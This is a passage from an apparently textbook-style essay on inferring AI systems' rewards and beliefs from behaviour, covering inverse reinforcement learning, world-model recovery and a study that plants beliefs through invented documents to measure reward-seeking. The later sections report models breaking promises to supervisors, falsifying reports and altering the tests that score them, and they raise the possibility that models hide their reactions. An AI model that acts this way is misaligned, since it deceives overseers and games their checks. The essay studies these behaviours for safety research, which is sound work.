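If we assume that we know the planner, the system's competence is no longer ambiguous, but several reward functions may still fit its behavior. *Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for these reward functions given a known policy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy that earns high rewards.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give every solution for agents that follow a softmax rule and take the future into account. They assume that we know how often the agent takes action a in situation s, written π(a | s), and the probability T(s′ | s, a) that the action leads to situation s′. The rewards that fit are

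f(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

Here λ sets how random the agent's choices are, and γ is the weight it gives to the next step compared with the present one. The function v gives the total value the agent expects from each situation onward. Any choice of v works, so one number per situation is left undetermined.

Suppose a cleaning robot decides at each step whether to spend the next step in the kitchen or the hallway. It chooses the kitchen 90 percent of the time, whichever room it is in. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.5, all three rows of this table fit its behavior.

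| What earns reward | Hallway to hallway | Hallway to kitchen | Kitchen to kitchen | Kitchen to hallway | Kitchen choices if the future had no weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the kitchen | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0 | 90% |
| Being in the kitchen already | 0 | 0 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 50% |
| Mostly leaving the kitchen | 0 | −1.8 | 6.2 | 8 | 14% |

In the last row, the robot is penalized for entering the kitchen and gets its largest rewards for leaving it. It still goes there 90 percent of the time, because it can collect those rewards only from the kitchen. We could tell the three reward functions apart if we could set γ to 0, so that the robot ignored future rewards. The final column shows the different habit each function would then predict.

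Cao and colleagues prove that this works in general. If we observe two agents with the same rewards but different values of γ, or in sufficiently different environments, at most one reward function (up to an added constant) fits both. This is hard to do with people, but an engineer can retrain a robot with a different γ or move the walls around it. We would still have to assume that the change didn't affect the robot's rewards.

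We can also choose a row by restricting the rewards. If the reward depends only on which room the robot is in, only the middle row is possible. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the exact condition for this to work. The method fails if some quantity that differs between situations has the same expected next value whatever the agent does, because we could then add that quantity to v without changing any choice. Like state-independent utility, the restriction is an assumption about goals.

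Without such a restriction, a solution that explains nothing always exists. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that setting the reward equal to ln π(a | s) fits any policy perfectly. In the example, this gives the top row, apart from a constant. This reward only restates how likely the robot is to take each action.

More rewards fit if they can depend on how an action turns out. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that a softmax policy then leaves us free to choose v and to move reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. Suppose the kitchen door sticks and the robot gets through half the time. A reward of 2 for getting through and 0 for failing has the same average as −8 for getting through and 10 for failing.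 If someone repairs the door, pushing it will be worth 2 under the first reward and −8 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that differences like this can leave the learned reward unconstrained wherever the new environment behaves differently from the old one.

A policy that never errs reveals even less about the reward than a softmax policy, because it shows which action is best but not by how much. For the same reason, noisy judgments can be more informative than perfect ones. Suppose a person compares short stretches of behavior and makes mistakes more often when two stretches are close in value. If we know exactly how the chance of a mistake depends on the difference in value, enough comparisons determine the reward for every possible step.

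Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) covers agents that don't discount the future by the same factor at each step. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyze what happens when the assumed planner is wrong. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study an agent that is still learning how to achieve its goals. They prove that an observer can infer the agent's rewards with guaranteed accuracy in some settings, and that no method can guarantee this in others.

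### Recovering beliefs when the goal is known

If we know the goal, we can use behavior to infer beliefs instead. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes research that does this with professional tennis players. We can reasonably assume that servers want to win the game, so where they serve reveals how they think direction affects their chances.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) gives a similar example with an AI system that chooses between two treatments and scores points for curing the patient. A hidden factor determines which treatment works, and researchers make it more common and note when the AI switches. Suppose the standard treatment cures 60 percent of patients, as the AI knows, and the new one works only for patients with the factor. If the AI switches once 80 percent of patients have the factor, it must believe that the new treatment cures 75 percent of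 those patients, since 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. But the researchers can infer this only if they know the AI's goal. If it valued a cure by the new treatment 25 percent more, the same switch would imply that it believes the new treatment cures 60 percent of those patients.

Richens, Abel and colleagues use this idea in *General agents contain world models* (2025) to recover everything an agent must know about how its environment responds to its actions. They study agents that accept a goal as an instruction, such as "get through the door and then reach the charger". The number of steps in a goal is its *depth*. The environment has finitely many situations, the agent can always see which one it is in, and it can get from any situation to any other. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so the agent need not be optimal.

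The procedure offers the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose a robot gets through the sticky door with probability 0.7, and we tell it to try ten times, returning to the door after each attempt. It must commit to getting through either at most r times or more than r times, and it succeeds if it meets the goal it chose. We then raise r from 0 to 10 and note when the robot switches from "more than" to "at most". With r = 6, the chance of getting through more than six times is 0.65, so the best choice is "more than". With r = 7, the chance of getting through at most seven times is 0.62, so the best choice is "at most". From a switch at r = 7, we can infer that the probability of getting through on each attempt is between about 0.65 and 0.74.

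More attempts give a narrower range. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered probability P is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For the door, an agent that does half as well as possible on goals of depth 101 gives an error of at most 0.09. At depth 10,001 the limit is 0.009. So an agent that does reasonably well at very long tasks must have a good model of its environment, even if it often fails. Rare events are an exception. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the limit at depth 101 is about 0.006, six times the probability itself, so the agent could be badly wrong about it.

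The bound also allows for some hidden preferences. Suppose the robot secretly cares half as much about "more than" goals as about "at most" goals. With ten attempts it switches at 6 instead of 7, and we wrongly conclude that the probability is between 0.55 and 0.65. With 100 attempts it switches at 68, which gives an estimate of about 0.68. The hidden preference matters less as the task gets longer, because both goals have a substantial chance of being met over a smaller share of the range. But if the robot ignores our instructions, δ is 1 and we learn nothing.

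Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent pursues only the immediate results of its next action, even a perfect policy puts no limits on any of the probabilities. For example, a robot that has to get through a door on its next step only needs to know whether pushing is more likely to work than pulling. It will push whether the chances are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1.

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 situations and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error was still low, and it fell as the agents mastered longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their situation and sometimes choose at random.

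The theorem assumes that the agent does well in the real environment, so the procedure recovers that environment's real probabilities. For an agent with false beliefs, Richens and colleagues instead assume that it does well by the standards of its own model, and the same procedure then recovers that model.

This conclusion is much stronger than Wald's complete class theorem allows. The theorem concerns one rule in one decision problem, and even with the losses fixed, Ann's habit showed only that her prior for rain was between 0.070 and 0.412. A robot that accepts a hundred goals in effect gives us a hundred rules, and one set of beliefs has to account for all of them. Richens and colleagues also note that theorems like Savage's can assign beliefs and utilities even to a policy that picks actions at random, though nobody would take such a policy as evidence that the agent had learned anything.

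### Predicting behavior in a new environment

Even if we know an AI system's goal and have watched it succeed, we may not be able to predict what it will do in other environments. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* with a medical AI that tries to cure as many patients as possible. They assume it makes the best decisions according to its own model of cause and effect, and that this model correctly predicts the results of each treatment in the training environment.

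Patients come in five equally common kinds, though nobody can tell which kind a patient is. Two kinds have healthy blood pressure. Treatment A cures one of these two kinds and treatment B cures both. Overall, A cures 40 percent of patients and B cures 60 percent, so the AI chooses B.

Now suppose every patient also takes a drug that makes their blood pressure healthy. For the three kinds of patient who used to have unhealthy blood pressure, the AI has never seen either treatment combined with the drug. It could believe that A cures from one to four of the five kinds, and that B cures from two to all five. It could therefore estimate B's advantage to be as low as −0.4 or as high as 0.8. Its past behavior fits both extremes, so we can't predict which treatment it will choose.

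The prediction improves if the new conditions were already common in training. If nine patients in ten had healthy blood pressure in training, and the treatments worked for them as before, A would cure between 45 and 55 percent and B between 90 and 100 percent, so we could be sure the AI would choose B. Bellot and colleagues also prove that watching an AI in several environments can tighten the limits. If we know that something has changed but not how, we can't infer anything about the AI's choice from its past behavior.

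Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI whose goal differs from the one its developers measure. Suppose the AI's own measure of health counts a patient as healthy in at least 90 percent of the cases in which the medical test does. The lower limit on B's advantage then falls from −0.4 to −0.64, and the limit on A's falls from −0.8 to −0.82. If we know nothing about how the AI's goal relates to the test, we can't make any prediction. So we can use their results to put bounds on what an AI with a roughly known goal might do, but not to discover a goal that we know nothing about.

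### Changing a model's beliefs

To identify an AI system's goals, researchers can change its beliefs and see whether its behavior changes with them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) does this with language models. During reinforcement learning, an automated *grader* scores a model's answers. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or whatever it believes the grader rewards. When the model believes the grader rewards what the developers want, both goals lead to the same behavior.

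Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, wanted to make a model believe that users and graders disagree. Telling it so in a prompt is unreliable because models may suspect a test. One model did what users wanted because it thought graders would reward that. The researchers therefore trained models further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, which described the made-up facts but never showed an AI acting on them.

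The researchers' early attempts changed beliefs about one party at a time and failed. After training a model to please OpenAI's leadership, they gave it documents saying that European law required a certain coding style. The model concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. Its behavior changed because of what it believed about the leadership, not because it had begun to care about European law.

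The final design tests pairs of parties with opposite preferences. For example, one copy of the model learns that the grader prefers one style and users prefer the opposite, while another copy learns the reverse. If each copy uses the style it learned the grader prefers, it can't be doing so to please users. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European law.

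To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. The method usually identified the right party. On short programming tasks, for example, the grader-pleasing version used one style 81 percentage points more often when it believed the grader preferred that style and users didn't. The exception was the user-pleasing version, which slightly favored the grader over users on three of the four sets of tasks. This may be because the original model already favored the grader and the extra training hadn't fully overcome that.

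They then tested four checkpoints (saved stages) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. For each checkpoint they trained 36 copies, covering every pair of parties, three coding styles and both directions of disagreement. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly, though the increase was weak or uncertain on some tasks. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, behavior changed much less between checkpoints, which counts against the idea that later checkpoints simply learned the documents better.

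The researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it needed that tool to finish its task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty. The other had learned that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken when the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty |
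|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The model's belief that the grader rewards finishing the task roughly doubled its odds of breaking a promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late one. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

Models that had learned to cheat were also more sensitive to the grader. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two models on programming tasks until they learned to alter the tests that scored them. On short tasks, Højmark and colleagues measured how far each model's coding style moved toward the grader's preference. After this training, the average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

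All these results depend on the documents changing the model's beliefs and little else. The same problem arose with Ann and Ben, whom we could tell apart only if both accepted the meteorologist's figure for how often it rains. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not recall the planted facts during a task, so a lack of response doesn't prove it is indifferent to the grader. Its concept of a grader may also differ from the one in the documents. More capable models might notice that someone has altered their beliefs and hide their reaction.

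The documents may also have changed more than the model's beliefs. At the early checkpoint, both sets made the model break fewer promises than before. The researchers suspect that training on so much text about honesty made it more honest in general. Comparing the two copies removes effects that both sets of documents share, but not effects that only one set has. The researchers did not broadly check whether the extra training changed the models' behavior on unrelated tasks.

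The late checkpoint's response is still good evidence that its honesty depended on what it thought the grader wanted, but it doesn't show why. A model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or seek approval to prevent its developers from changing some other goal. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking, since both make a model respond to the same beliefs while a grader is present. Researchers could tell these motives apart by convincing a model that the grader's verdict no longer affects its training and seeing whether it still tries to please the grader.

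### Looking inside the network

An AI's developers can also record everything that happens inside it. Højmark and colleagues cite two results that Anthropic published in 2026. A monitor that reads internal activity found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Simple probes of Claude Fable 5 showed that it represents environments differently depending on how easy they are to cheat in. When researchers suppressed its representation of the grader, its behavior changed and it earned less reward in training.

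The Fable result shows that the representation affects what the model does, which a correlation alone could not establish. But it is unclear whether the researchers weakened a belief or a goal. The model might have scored lower because it could no longer predict what the grader would reward, or because it still could but no longer acted on those predictions. They could test this by asking the model to predict the grader's scores on other models' answers. The suppressed activity was probably part of a belief if the model's predictions got worse, and part of a goal if they stayed accurate but the model stopped acting on them.

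Researchers train a probe to find a particular quantity, and Richens and colleagues warn that it can then be unclear whether the knowledge is in the network, the probe or the combination. Their procedure avoids this problem because it uses only the agent's choices. But it could miss knowledge that an agent has and uses badly, which a probe might find.

Finding separate representations of beliefs and goals would rule out many accounts of a system. If a network predicted the results of each action, scored them and took the action with the highest score, we would have good reason to reject the planner that acts from habit. We could not rule out the reversed planner this way, because the same numbers would fit if we called the scores penalties and said that the network always chooses the worst result.

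Separate representations might not settle the choice between Ann's pairing and Ben's either. Suppose a network that controls an umbrella stores a number for rain. As with the quantity in Ann's brain, researchers could read this number as a probability only by comparing it with the network's number for an event whose probability they know. Interpreting the number is easier with an AI than with Ann, because researchers can also copy it into a task with a different goal and check whether the network bets as a probability of 0.2 would justify.
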